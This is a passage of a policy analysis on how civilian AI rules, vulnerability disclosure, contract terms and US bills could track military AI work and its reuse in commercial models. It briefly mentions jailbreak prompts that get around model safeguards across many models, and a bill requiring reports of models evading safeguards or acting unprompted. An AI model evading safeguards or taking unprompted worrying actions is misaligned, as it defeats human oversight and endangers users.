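Deborah Cheverton, who spent fifteen years at the British defence ministry, argues in a 2025 Atlantic Council paper that the boundaries of the exemptions are "porous", so civilian rules affect armies in three ways. Rules for general-purpose models change the products available to everyone. Courts may interpret civilian law in ways that restrict domestic counterterrorism or make agencies liable for harm. Somebody in the supply chain also has to pay for compliance.

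Some of these effects could harm security. For example, even if an army kept its own tools out of a public register of AI models, the register might still list the commercial models they are built on, which an enemy could study. Privacy and copyright law could reduce the data available for training. Restrictions on police AI could raise the price of similar military tools, because suppliers would have fewer customers to share the development cost.

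Cheverton advises defence officials to help write civilian rules instead of relying on exemptions. She also wants military technical standards to match civilian ones as far as possible. Matching standards would let armed forces use civilian solutions and test methods, and would be especially useful where the two sectors operate together, as military and civilian aircraft do in shared airspace.

PrimerAI, which sells AI to the military, sponsored the paper, and most of the paper's examples are hypothetical. But its main argument is convincing, because the Pentagon now depends on companies whose largest markets are civilian. This means that an exemption protects defence less than it appears to, and that legislators should consider the harm civilian rules do to the military.

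Critics of the exemptions could make military AI safer by strengthening the duties on general-purpose models, without first having to win a fight with governments over the exemptions. Suppliers that serve both markets can carry civilian standards into military work. But stronger duties would not reveal what happens inside exempt projects, such as what a ministry's testers found, and the same suppliers can just as easily carry military lessons into civilian products.

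### Disclosure by review

Security agencies may find weaknesses in commercial AI that civilian users need to know about. The US government already faces this problem with ordinary software. Its Vulnerabilities Equities Process decides whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw or keep it for intelligence work. Under the charter that the White House published in November 2017, the process has five main steps:

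1. An agency that discovers a flaw not yet publicly known submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, with a recommendation to disclose or keep it.
2. The secretariat alerts the other agencies, which have five working days to say whether they have an interest in the flaw.
3. A board decides, by vote if its members cannot agree. Members come from the Pentagon and intelligence agencies, but also from departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Energy.
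4. An agency that disagrees can take the dispute to the National Security Council.
5. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government normally tells the manufacturer within seven working days. If the board keeps it, it reconsiders the decision every year.

There is little public information about how the government handles the software flaws it knows about. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say whether it had used them first. The first official annual figure, released in 2025, showed 39 disclosures in 2023, including ten flaws that had first gone through the process in earlier years. The government did not reveal how many flaws it was still keeping secret.

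Some flaws never reach the board because the charter allows exceptions for agreements with outside partners. In 2016 the FBI said it could not submit the method it had used to open a dead attacker's iPhone because it had bought the tool without the technical details. The NSA also reportedly kept the flaw behind EternalBlue secret for years while the process was in place.

An AI version could require agencies to report dangerous weaknesses they find in commercial models to a board that included health and consumer regulators. Someone would then have to decide what civilian users should learn, so the fifth condition would no longer hold for test results held by the government. The requirement would not cover what a company learned on its own.

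Disclosure is also riskier for AI than for ordinary software. A manufacturer can usually repair a software flaw, but a developer may have no reliable fix for a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. Khlaaf and colleagues cite research in which such attacks worked on many models, so a public warning about one model could help people attack others. The board might have to warn developers privately, and civilian users would still depend on secret decisions.

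### Contract terms

A government can restrict reuse through its contracts without waiting for a new law. In April 2025 a White House memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, directed American civilian agencies to bar suppliers permanently from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without its consent. The memorandum excludes national security systems. If defence contracts included the same term and extended it to tuned weights, the fourth condition would no longer hold for either the data or the weights.

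Such a ban would be much harder to justify for methods. In the opening example, it would leave banks and hospitals with a model that loses track of long documents, even though the fix contains no military secrets. It would also be almost impossible to enforce, because engineers would remember the methods. Companies might refuse the work, as some chip makers stayed out of the Very High Speed programme.

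Requiring companies to declare reuse would be less burdensome. The company could tell a civilian regulator that it had changed its training method after tests on defence material, without describing the material. If the regulator could then ask for tests of the commercial model, the fifth condition would no longer hold. Companies might worry about losing customers who dislike military work, so the regulator could keep the declaration confidential.

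Under either term, the people best placed to enforce the contract may not want to. The Pentagon hopes its briefings will help companies improve their technology, so it has little reason to punish them for reusing what they learn. A civilian regulator would need its own right to receive and check the declaration.

### Following projects after the money ends

Some public funders do more than the European Defence Fund to track the technology they fund. Horizon Europe, the EU's civilian research programme, expects recipients to try to put their results to use for up to four years after a project ends. In the United States, contractors that keep the rights to a federally funded invention must report how they are using it if the funding agency asks.

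The Commission could ask defence consortia to report each year, perhaps for five years, which products use their results. This would give regulators an answer to the question Besliu put to Hensoldt and Indra. The reports would help show whether the fourth condition holds, and if a reported civilian use triggered an assessment, the fifth condition would no longer hold.

But companies can report only what they can identify, and a lesson that an engineer took to another team is harder to list than a licence or a reused piece of software. The reporting duty would also miss companies that adapt commercial models under ordinary defence contracts, which is how most military AI now seems to develop. Small companies would have to keep filing reports after their funding ended, so the Commission might limit the duty to software and AI models.

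### Bills before Congress

The bill most relevant to this problem is the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand. Vincent (2026) describes it in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. The bill would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to report their security practices, who has access to their model weights, and any cases where a model evaded safeguards or took worrying actions unprompted. They would also have to confirm every 90 days that the information was still accurate.

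Companies would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, and seven days to report a serious weakness in a model. The second condition would then hold only in part, because suppliers would face some enforceable rules. But the reports would go to the Pentagon, and civilian regulators would not see them unless Congress also required the Pentagon to share them.

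The FRONTIER Act is a broader civilian bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and others. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with stricter duties for larger developers. A new official in the Commerce Department would license outside evaluators, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The evaluators would need access to a model's development records to tell whether a dangerous ability came from military work.

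The bill would also replace differing state rules with uniform national standards, which could affect the California and New York laws. It went to committee on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In June, a House panel advanced another Obernolte bill, which would put the federal AI standards centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). That would give civilian AI testing a firmer legal basis. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

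On 19 November, Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released only an outline of another bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The annual defence bill has better prospects, because Congress passes one almost every year. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged legislators to use the bill to protect safety, ethics and compliance with the law in military AI. Congress could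 also use it to make suppliers declare when they reuse military data or methods in commercial models.
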